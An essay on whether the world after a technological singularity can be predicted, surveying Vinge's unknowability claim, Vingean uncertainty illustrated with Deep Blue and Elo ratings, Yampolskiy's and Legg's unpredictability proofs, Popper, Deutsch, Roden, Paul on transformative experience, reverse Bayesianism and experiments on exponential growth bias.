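Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He considered a future completely unpredictable only if we have to give every possibility the same probability. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but people had good reason to think it very likely. By this standard, someone who can rule out only a few futures has still predicted something.

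Physics rules out quite a lot, even for a superintelligence. It very probably cannot send signals faster than light, and it cannot build a device that copies unknown quantum states. Two groups of researchers discovered the second limit in 1982, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen took this as a sign that other limits probably remain unnoticed. Computer scientists have also proved that at least one problem has no efficient solution on an ordinary or quantum computer, and greater intelligence would not change that.

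Nielsen thought that people were conflating two ideas. The first, which he called the incomprehensibility hypothesis, is that nobody can make predictions about a world that AI dominates. The second, the defeatist hypothesis, is that new technology will be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict. The defeatist conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. If technology will one day do everything that physics allows, forecasters have good reason to find out what physics allows, and that work is far from finished. But Nielsen did not claim that this would tell us much about daily life, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop, since they are hard to forecast even in today's society.

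His definition of prediction also assumes that the forecaster has a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. An anonymous contributor to the 1998 thread *Re: The Singularity* noted that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, which nobody finds alarming, whereas Vinge worried about "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". The contributor thought that things had not come to that, since people could still imagine plenty of possibilities and some of the boundaries around them, and even Benjamin Franklin had thought of cryonics. This seems right about the past, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody's list will include the possibility that comes true.

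### Vinge gives some ground

Bostrom pointed out that someone who believed in complete unpredictability would have no reason to try to steer the future. That belief could be discouraging and still be true, but his point shows how much it rules out. Someone who held it could not say even that one course of action was more likely than another to end in disaster, and it's hard to find anyone who thinks that. Vinge didn't think so when, in his 1993 paper, he compared the singularity to an avalanche that people were about to start. He wrote that they had the freedom to set its initial conditions, though they might not be able to tell which nudge was the right one. Bostrom thought that a good deal was predictable, including some of the behaviour of competing posthumans and perhaps the general shape of a world whose rulers' values we knew.

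Sandberg and Hanson were more worried about the effect of the word "unknowable" on discussion. Hanson called it a mental block that kept many clever people from thinking seriously past a certain date. Worse, he reported, Vinge's fans regularly told people off for attempting any analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

Some members of the Extropians list thought the greater danger was false confidence. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) enjoyed Hanson's paper, which derived predictions about posthuman behaviour from first principles, but complained that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it. In the same thread, Leitl (1998) called it dangerous to believe in useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because they gave the illusion of sensible planning.

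In his reply to all thirteen commentators, Vinge wrote that he was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine equal to a human being, and he found it interesting that this group mostly doubted his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He then retreated to a weaker claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively different (and less knowable) than in the past", and he thought this "mild form" still very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about abstract thought. But he wrote that his intuition still made him support the strong version, even though he had found a more level-headed view more and more plausible over the previous five or ten years.

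One level-headed view is that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no bigger than a person's. Most of what happens in a human mind is outside awareness, and a superhuman could be a fairly ordinary decision-maker with extraordinarily good intuitions. Vinge thought such a creature "fairly imaginable". Its behavior would still be hard to predict, since its intuitions would come from processes that we couldn't follow. Vinge also said that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans was "a matter of life and death".

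Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Mitchell Porter, who had also sent in a commentary, joked to the list that he had found the answers by flipping a coin and could confirm that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible.

Vinge continued to use the word "unknowable". After retiring from teaching, he told Blaschke of *Strange Horizons* that the world after a singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. In a 2008 interview, published by Orban in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he described himself as more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people and repeated his goldfish comparison. *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011) records the phrase "essentially unknowable". In his 2005 slides, however, he wrote only "less knowable". Perhaps he kept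 the more careful wording for audiences that were likely to argue.

At the time, Yudkowsky took a stronger position than Vinge. In a September 1998 post, he included both unknowability and changes in the basic rules in his concept of the singularity, and elsewhere in the debate he denied that any familiar principle would survive. He later wrote much of the material about AI on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas. Its page *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

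### Losing to Deep Blue

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will reach. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so to build it they had to give up predicting its exact moves. But they knew it would try to win because they knew how it chose its moves, and as they improved it, they became more confident that it would succeed.

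Chess ratings let us put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player rated d points above her opponent should have an average score per game of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. At a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, which means that the stronger player wins at least 98 games in every hundred.

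Suppose the weaker player tries to predict her opponent's moves and has an even chance of guessing each one. She would guess all 40 moves correctly in about one in a trillion games. She can be almost certain that she will lose, yet have practically no chance of predicting the full sequence of moves. If her opponent improves, she should become more confident that she will lose and less confident about the moves.

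A chess player facing Deep Blue does not build her belief about the result out of her beliefs about the individual moves. Arbital shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose that on every turn she writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that chooses its moves at random, using her probabilities. On any given turn, she assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

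Suppose that on each turn you give a total of 5 per cent to moves that are terrible, because you can't rule out that they conceal something clever. In 40 turns, RandomBlue has an 87 per cent chance of playing at least one of them, while Deep Blue will hardly ever play one, because it can calculate that they are terrible. So if RandomBlue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue makes one, you have probably missed something and should expect to lose sooner.

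A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out every consequence of every move, so her beliefs about the machine's moves would determine her beliefs about the result. The rest of us have to reason about the result directly, from what we know of the machine's aims and strength. This is a serious problem for Vinge's argument, which assumed that you can't foresee what an agent will bring about unless you can follow its thinking.

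### When nobody knows the goal

Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because everyone knows that Deep Blue is programmed to win. Imagine that somebody has tossed a coin and, on tails, reprogrammed the machine to lose, which it does equally well. You know that it is 800 points stronger than you, but you don't know how the coin fell. Your forecast of its score is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as for two equal players. The forecast stays at 0.5 however strong the machine becomes. If you are 90 per cent sure that it is programmed to win, you should expect it to score about 0.89, and no further improvement in its play can take that figure above 0.9, because your confidence about its goal limits your confidence about the result.

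Clemmensen made this sort of objection to Hanson's assumptions. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. Developers train today's large AI models on enormous amounts of data and cannot look up the resulting goals in the code.

According to Arbital, an agent's methods can be easier to guess than its aims. If we found a well-made alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, because nearly any large project needs energy. If an agent's actions keep leading to the same kind of result, an observer may also infer that this result is its goal and expect more of it. But this requires a record of the agent's past behaviour, which doesn't exist until the agent does. Anyone forecasting from before the singularity has to rely on general points such as the need for energy.

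Chess is also easier to forecast because it is a closed game, with fixed rules, 64 squares and three possible results. A forecast that White will win therefore covers everything the players care about. Outside a closed game, knowing that an agent will reach its goal leaves almost everything else open. Someone who was certain that a superintelligence would cure cancer would know something important about the future, but not whether hospitals would still exist or who would run them.

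Vinge had come close to this idea. In his reply to Nielsen, he recalled having suggested, perhaps through one of his characters, that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after a singularity. This was a bold prediction about results, given that he thought the means unknowable. He conceded that Nielsen had found some exceptions. But his original argument had gone on to ask, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" Predicting that people will achieve their current goals does not help much in predicting what they will want next.

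### Two proofs of unpredictability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offered a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter system, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

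This argument extends the one about Deep Blue's moves from chess to everything. Its loophole is that a person could predict a machine's decisions by running a copy of it, without being superintelligent. Even without the loophole, the argument shows only that people can't predict *all* of a superior agent's actions. They may be able to predict many. If Deep Blue is in check and has one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict that move. Yampolskiy's proof is also compatible with confident predictions about results.

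Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a more general result in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors are computer programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s, guessing each digit before they see it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

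Take any predictor p. Run it, see which digit it is about to guess, write down the other one, and carry on like this for ever. The resulting sequence makes p wrong every single time. The program that generates it consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most some fixed number of bits, c, more complex than p. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. The contrary sequence can't be among them, so its complexity must be greater than n, which gives

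K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can cope with everything up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n. Legg also showed that such predictors exist, with a complexity only slightly above n. But for any given system of mathematical axioms, there is a complexity beyond which the system cannot prove that any predictor is that good.

Legg's result shows that, even in principle, no forecaster with a fixed set of tools can learn to predict everything a computer could do. For any particular level of complexity, however, the limit is the forecaster's capacity, and a more complex forecaster can overcome it.

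It is less clear how much this has to do with a singularity. The theorem concerns a predictor that must learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity, whereas people after a singularity would have to deal with only some of them. Complexity is also a poor guide to how hard a sequence is to predict. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros almost certainly has a complexity of roughly a million bits, yet a predictor that always guesses zero will learn it. Conversely, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end would fit on a few pages, but nobody could predict its moves because nobody has the time to run it. Legg's measure of complexity does not include running time.

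The worst case matters when an agent can gain by being unpredictable. Legg's contrary sequence is like a penalty taker who always knows which way the goalkeeper will dive. A superintelligence in conflict with people might well try to do the same, and would often succeed if it could model them accurately. But an agent building a bridge has no particular reason to surprise anyone about its location.

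## The argument from new knowledge, concepts and experiences

An agent with no wish to surprise anyone may still do so by discovering something. Long before Broderick wondered what engineers would cook up in their labs, the philosopher Karl Popper had turned this difficulty into a general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which came out as a book in 1957. "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its future, as Marx thought he had done for capitalism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's reasoning in five steps:

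1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

Only the first three steps matter for a singularity. McDonough illustrates them with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and bring mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

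Popper thought the second step decisive because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". The word "only" makes this true by definition, since anything we know today isn't something we shall only know tomorrow. The remark doesn't establish how much of tomorrow's knowledge is of that kind, and Popper admitted that it fell short of a proof.

Karl Popper claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, because it would always finish the prediction too late. He extended this to whole societies. But the proof is about predicting oneself. A chemistry teacher can predict quite well what her pupils will have found out by Friday, because she already knows it. The limit therefore applies to whoever knows most. After a singularity, machines might foresee much of what people were about to discover, while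 people could not foresee what the machines would discover.

The third step is also too strong to follow from the first two. New knowledge can strongly influence history and still leave parts of it predictable. Popper conceded something like this right after stating the argument, when he wrote that social scientists, and economists in particular, can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. If a city caps rents far below what tenants would pay, an economist can predict a shortage of flats without foreseeing any inventions.

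McDonough adds that a forecast is itself new knowledge. Capitalists could read Marx, learn where capitalism was weak, and change their ways before the revolution came. A convincing forecast of disaster after a singularity might likewise fail because people acted on it.

### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, had attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *After Virtue* (1981) he gave the argument its best-known example. A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, since the prediction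 has to contain the concept.

That seems right, but many inventions do not consist mainly of a concept. Physicists have had the idea of a fusion power station since the middle of the twentieth century, but nobody has yet built one that supplies a city. Without the concept of a wheel, the man's companion could still have made a useful prediction about what the invention would do, for example that someone would eventually find a way for two people to move a load that then took six.

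Sometimes a forecaster can even get much of the content right. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted that an unknown element would fill a gap in his table of the elements, with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about 5.9 times that of water. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9. MacIntyre could fairly reply that Mendeleev already had the concept of an element. But plenty of other discoveries also require no new concept, and his argument doesn't apply to them.

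It is also possible to know the physical limits of a machine that nobody has thought of. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that there is a largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work. In modern terms, that share is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and *T*c the temperature at which it gives heat off, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that works between 600 and 300 kelvin can never convert more than half. Rudolf Diesel built his engine some seventy years later, and Carnot's limit already applied to it. (Exploratory engineering uses physics the other way round, to show what future machines could at least do.)

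Likely uses are harder to foresee. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) distinguish new ways of acting from new consequences in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper on how people's beliefs should change when they discover new possibilities. When Enrico Fermi achieved the first artificial chain reaction in 1942, he gave people a new way to make electricity and explosions, both of which they already knew about. Syphilis, however, was a consequence of sex that Europeans did not know about before Columbus sailed. Uses are much easier to foresee when only the way of acting is new, but even then people misjudge which uses will matter most. When Thomas Edison listed the uses of his phonograph in 1878, he put dictation first and music fourth.

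Neither Popper nor MacIntyre mentions a rate of change, but a simple model can show how faster discovery would affect forecasts. If discoveries large enough to ruin a forecast arrive at random, once every 25 years on average, the chance that a forecast survives for *t* years is e^(−*t*/25), which falls to one half after about 17 years. If discoveries come *k* times as fast, the chance is e^(−*kt*/25), which falls to one half after 1.7 years when *k* is 10 and after just over six days when *k* is 1,000.

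Faster progress brings the limit closer in time but doesn't change it. Someone in 1900 who couldn't conceive of the internet would have found it no harder to imagine if it had been due in 1901. Popper's point is that people also get such things wrong when knowledge grows at its usual rate. This looks like a limit in principle on anticipating the content of radically new ideas, and people have always lived with it.

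### Understanding without foreseeing

A review in Physics Today points out that David Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch is very confident about what people can understand but very pessimistic about what they can foresee.

Deutsch also claims that people are universal explainers. A review on the website Fourmilab summarises this as the view that human minds can in principle explain everything, either by persisting in guesswork and criticism or by building whatever tools they need. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on the site Fallible Pieces, traces the claim to the universality of computation, the same idea that Damien Sullivan used against Vinge. Deutsch concludes that there can be no superhuman minds in Vinge's strong sense, only thinking of the human kind done faster and with more memory.

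The pessimistic half is about what Deutsch calls prophecy. In a sentence Zender quotes in an online notebook, Deutsch says that where new knowledge is going to make a significant difference, no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome". Zender adds that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not consider them unlikely.

The two halves of Deutsch's view are consistent because people can understand an explanation only after someone has thought of it. Mark Twain, for example, could have followed an account of 1997 that he could not have written. Deutsch's position is nearly the reverse of Vinge's. He thinks that people could understand the world after a singularity, and that the world of 2126 would be unforeseeable even without one.

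Taken literally, though, the remark about probability is too strong. A grandmaster may beat an amateur with an idea nobody has played before, but the Elo formula still gave her a 99 per cent chance of winning. Roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and companies plan around that figure although every trial produces new knowledge. Deutsch could answer that chess has a fixed set of possible results and that drug trials are designed to answer the same question each time. That is a good answer, but it narrows the claim from new knowledge in general to unfamiliar kinds of outcome.

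The British philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds may be unable to grasp some properties. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thought that people might likewise be closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. They can observe their experiences through introspection and can examine brains, but neither method shows them both or gives them a concept that would connect the two.

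Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, objected that monkeys don't wonder about electrons, because they can't understand the question either. People do wonder about consciousness, which suggests that their position is different. But people may be able to ask a question without being able to understand its answer, so the objection weakens McGinn's example without refuting his general claim. Both views are hard to test, because a problem that stays unsolved for a thousand years may be beyond human understanding or just very hard.

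This dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to. An anaesthetist can confidently predict that enough propofol will make a patient lose consciousness, even if McGinn is right that nobody will ever understand consciousness. Similarly, people might learn what a superhuman mind tends to do, even if it used concepts they couldn't grasp and they could never follow its reasons.

### Making them or becoming them

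The British philosopher David Roden centres his account of posthumans on the need to have something to observe first. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) presents this account as a response to Vinge. It starts from the Wide Human, Roden's term for the system of interdependent people, domesticated animals, languages, institutions and machines, in which even a toothbrush counts as human. A posthuman is something descended from that system that has become able, through technical change, to function and reproduce outside it. Its descendants are also posthuman.

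Intelligence is not part of the definition. An AI that people have to build, power and maintain is not posthuman, however intelligent it is. One of Roden's candidates for a posthuman is a being that no longer thinks in anything like sentences. It would have no beliefs of the form "Lima is in Peru", and it might separate from human society as a new species separates from an old one.

Roden gives two reasons why nobody could know beforehand what posthumans would be like. First, many different technologies might produce them, and the only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working example, by which time the process may have started. Second, he thinks a disconnection would probably be *diachronically emergent*, meaning that people could not infer its nature from the starting conditions and would have to let the process run. But he also holds that people have a duty to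 evaluate what their technology may lead to, so he concludes that they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules, shows that emergence of this kind doesn't always prevent prediction. One pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Nobody can see this by looking at the rules, but a computer can find it out in a fraction of a second, long before somebody working through the steps on squared paper would finish. When people can simulate a process faster than it runs, they can predict emergent results that they couldn't work out unaided. But a simulation good enough to show what a posthuman mind was like might contain one, in which case Roden would be right.

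We can also infer more from his definition than he suggests. Anything that can function and reproduce outside the human system must find its own energy, repair itself and copy itself without help. This is only an outline, but we can infer it before any posthuman exists.

Some philosophers who call themselves rationalists think that we can know much more. Wolfendale (2018), in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, wants to separate reason from the animal that happens to have it, and credits Reza Negarestani with a similar project. If reason has a structure of its own, any successor that reasons will share that structure with people. Roden replied in Synthetic Zero's *An excellent and compact outline of some differences between posthumanism and transhumanism* (2014) that Negarestani had generalised from a uniquely human case. This is a fair objection, because there is only one case to study.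 But Roden also has no example of a mind that has human-level abilities but lacks sentences, so both positions are guesses for now.

Still, Roden does not think that posthumans would be unknowable. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), he had allowed that they might be "unintelligible in human terms", but three years later he saw no grounds for believing that any being is uninterpretable in principle. That would require a fixed human essence with fixed limits, and he rejects essences. This argument seems too quick, because human brains could have limits even if humans have no essence. He is more persuasive when he makes the practical suggestion that if technology could produce posthumans, it might also produce intermediaries who could think in both human and posthuman ways and interpret each side to the other.

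Roden's ethical conclusion depends on how much harm finding out could do. Someone may have an interest in knowing how a strange mushroom tastes, but she has a stronger interest in not eating it until she knows whether it is poisonous. Roden recognises that some disconnections could be disastrous for people. He answers that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including the decision to give a technology up. This answer rules out the strictest kind of caution, but not milder kinds. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a related worry, that posthumans might be agents without being moral agents, since morality requires motivation and emotion as well as reflection.

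### Supposing and imagining

Broderick wrote that *imagination* fails, but the word covers two abilities. People can suppose that something is so and work out the consequences without picturing it, but to imagine what it is like, they have to call up the experience or something close to it. René Descartes drew this distinction in 1641, when he observed that he understood a figure with a thousand sides as well as he understood a triangle, but could not picture it. Anyone can work out that its angles add up to (1,000 − 2) × 180, or 179,640 degrees, but the picture in their head would fit a figure with 999 sides equally well.

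The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the second ability has strict limits. She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red, and most philosophers agree that no amount of reading could have taught her this. Paul Churchland and Dennett are among the few who disagree. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having that kind of experience. She calls it *personally transformative* if it changes your point of view so deeply that even your core preferences may change. Tasting a durian for the first time is epistemically transformative, because it tastes unlike any other fruit. Becoming a parent, she thinks, is transformative in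 both ways.

If Paul is right, nobody living before a singularity can imagine what it would be like to merge with another mind. Thomas Nagel made a similar point about bats in 1974. He could imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but he could learn from this only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat.

Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, replies that people can often build a new experience out of old ones by adding, taking away and modifying, which she calls imaginative scaffolding. Someone who has hiked other desert trails can imagine a new one well enough to decide whether to go. Paul would accept that, because a new trail isn't a new *kind* of experience. But Kind doubts that anyone can say where new kinds begin. People who have climbed Everest often report that it changed their lives in ways they could not have understood beforehand. Yet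 an experienced climber has already been on Kilimanjaro, used crampons and an oxygen mask, and pushed herself to her limits. Everest is a new kind of experience only if "climbing Everest" counts as a kind, and by that standard "eating this particular strawberry" might count too. Kind concludes that considerably fewer experiences are beyond imagination than Paul's side believes.

Other philosophers have asked when imagination can teach people anything. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that it never does, because people find in a mental image only what they have put there. Kind argued in an earlier paper that imagination can teach people something if they follow two constraints: they must imagine the world as it is apart from the change in question, and they must follow that change through. Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, gives the example of someone who imagines running up to a stream and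 jumping to find out whether he can clear it. Whether he imagines landing on the far bank depends more on his experience of his own body than on his wishes.

But imagining a jump only works while past experience still applies. On the Moon, the same take-off would carry the jumper about six times as far, yet he would still imagine landing in the water. He could get the right answer by calculating the distance with gravity a sixth as strong. Anyone thinking about life after a singularity is in a similar position, and would do well to rely on calculation rather than mental pictures.

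Practice may help somewhat. Kind (2022), in *Learning to Imagine*, treats imagination as a trainable skill, and *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, a contribution to a symposium on Paul's work, also emphasises that imagination can be educated. How far training could go depends on the experience being imagined. Someone who has struggled to remember a name and then found it has at least a start on imagining a perfect memory, but much less to build on when imagining sensing magnetic fields or sharing her thoughts with a dozen other people.

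According to the Notre Dame reviewer, Roden also thinks that some experience is "dark", meaning that it can influence what people feel and do without helping them to describe it. For example, most people can tell two nearly identical reds apart side by side but, if shown one of them the next day, could not say which it was. This complicates Roden's own proposal, because even somebody who became posthuman might not be able to tell the rest of us what it was like.

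None of this prevents people from predicting behaviour. Nobody knows what it is like to find a moth by sonar, but biologists can predict that a bat closing in on one will speed up its calls to more than a hundred a second. Mary, still in her room, can predict that most drivers will stop at a red light. Nagel draws the same distinction in his own passage, since he had no trouble imagining what bats do. That we cannot imagine a being's experience does not imply that we cannot predict its actions.

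An important exception is an experience that changes what somebody wants, because a forecast based on their present wishes may then go wrong. Demographers can still predict how new parents will behave, because billions of people have become parents before. But nobody has become posthuman, so a forecaster could not look up how the experience usually changes people's preferences. If the future's rulers start out human and then change, this problem affects Bostrom's suggestion that we might predict the future from their values.

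### None of the above

Suppose, then, that a forecaster has listed every outcome she can think of and suspects that the real one is missing. The standard remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, *N*, which says that none of the listed outcomes is right. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this in 1970 for scientific theories. With two listed hypotheses, *H*₁ and *H*₂, Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence *E* becomes

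P(*H*₁|*E*) = P(*E*|*H*₁)P(*H*₁) / [P(*E*|*H*₁)P(*H*₁) + P(*E*|*H*₂)P(*H*₂) + P(*E*|*N*)P(*N*)].

We have no guide to estimating P(*E*|*N*), the probability of the evidence if the truth is something nobody has thought of, because the catch-all is too indefinite to tell us what evidence to expect. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, recommended comparing the listed hypotheses with one another instead. If we divide P(*H*₁|*E*) by P(*H*₂|*E*), the shared denominator cancels, and the catch-all term goes with it. The forecaster can then say that one future is three times as likely as another without knowing how likely either is.

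Karni and Vierø apply a similar idea to the discovery of a new possibility. They define a state of the world as a full list of what each available action would lead to. If each of two drugs either cures a disease or fails, there are 2² = 4 states. A doctor then discovers a third possible result that she had never considered: a drug of this type might abolish the need for sleep. There are now 3² = 9 states. In the example below, she gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2.

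| First drug | Second drug | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures | Cures | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Cures | Fails | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Fails | Cures | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| At least one abolishes sleep (five states) | | Not considered | 0.20 |

Each old probability shrinks by a fifth, so the ratios between them stay the same. After the discovery, two cures are still four times as likely as two failures. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and divides their probability proportionally among the rest. Here probability moves the opposite way, from existing possibilities to new ones, which is why Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism.

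The model doesn't supply the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't tell people what to believe at the start either, which is true but doesn't help someone who needs the number. A more serious problem is that discoveries often give evidence about the old possibilities. If the doctor learns that sleeplessness comes from an ingredient that also makes a cure more likely, the old ratios ought to change. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because becoming aware of something new can change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) had already relaxed the model so that a discovery can rule out states that once seemed possible.

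In that first model, people never expect to be surprised again, however often they have been surprised before. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct this by adding "none of the above" to the possible results. The doctor then begins with nine states and can fully describe four of them. After the discovery she has sixteen and can fully describe nine, so the number she can't fully describe has risen from five to seven. That number doesn't determine how much probability to give them. When explorers found unknown parts of the Earth, fewer remained to find, but after the discovery of the structure of DNA, biologists had good reason to think they knew less than they had supposed.

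In the model, people can also attach a value to results they cannot describe. Someone who dreads the unknown gives such results a low value and acts cautiously, while someone who finds the unknown exciting does the opposite. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to welcome a singularity.

We can sometimes estimate the probability of a surprise from experience. I. J. Good, who gave the intelligence explosion its name, published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If you have caught *N* butterflies, and *n* of them belong to species that you have seen exactly once, the chance that the next one belongs to a species you have never seen is about *n*/*N*. With 200 butterflies and 24 such species, it is 12 per cent. You don't need to know what the new species looks like, but you do have to assume that the next butterfly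 comes from the same place as the others. A forecaster could count how often past decades brought something that nobody had listed as a possibility, and use the result for another decade of the same sort. She could not use it for the decades after a singularity, because they would be too different from the ones she had counted.

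## Experiments on how people imagine fast change

Psychologists have spent about fifty years testing how people extrapolate accelerating growth. Most people project compounding growth too close to a straight line, a large error called exponential growth bias. For example, something that doubles every year for ten years grows to 1,024 times its original size. Someone who assumes that it gains the same amount every year as it did in the first will expect it to reach only 11 times its original size.

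A person who makes this mistake will find fast growth shocking even if it involves no new ideas or superhuman minds. That could explain part of what Broderick called a failure of imagination. This part looks the easiest to correct, because anyone who can double a number ten times can work out the answer.

### Extending the line

In the classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would take the index to about 22,000. Nine out of ten guessed less than half of that. Explaining exponential growth to people beforehand did not improve their guesses, and people who dealt with growth processes at work did no better.

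Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), sum up the result in a formula. When a quantity multiplies by e^b each year, people extrapolate as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth exponent they take into account, and α is a general adjustment, usually close to 1. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, people who saw the numbers would expect the index to reach about 400, and those who saw the graph about 180. Watching for longer doesn't seem to help either, as *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) reports.

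Researchers still cite the 1975 study heavily, although *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls it seriously flawed. Apart from Hamann's objections, the pollution task has no single right answer. A fourth-degree polynomial (a curve built from powers of time up to the fourth) passes exactly through all five numbers and reaches 4,353 in the target year, but anyone who extrapolated that curve perfectly would count as badly biased.

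Later experiments mostly avoid this problem by telling people the growth rate. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), asked a representative sample of Americans to compare the values of two financial assets and paid them for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. In the model behind the study, a person with accuracy *a* believes that one dollar at interest rate *i* will grow in *T* years to

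(1 + *ai*)^*T* + (1 − *a*)*iT*.

If *a* is 1, the formula gives ordinary compound interest, and if *a* is 0, it gives a straight line. The median person had an *a* of 0.6, about a third of the sample were at 0, and 96 per cent were below 1. For the quantity that doubles every year, where *i* is 1, the formula predicts that the median person would expect 114-fold growth in ten years. That is about ten times the straight-line estimate but only a ninth of the actual growth.

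Three-quarters of the sample gave the exact answer when the interest had no time to compound, so most of them could calculate a percentage. More educated people were no more accurate. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants likewise expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years, and so greatly underestimated what they would have at retirement.

### Correcting the error

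The Covid-19 pandemic let psychologists study how people perceive exponential growth in something they cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

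In the second experiment, half the participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and stating that cases were in fact doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other group's, but reading the text only partly corrected the error. Because the other group wasn't told the doubling time, the improvement may owe as much to that fact as to the warning about bias.

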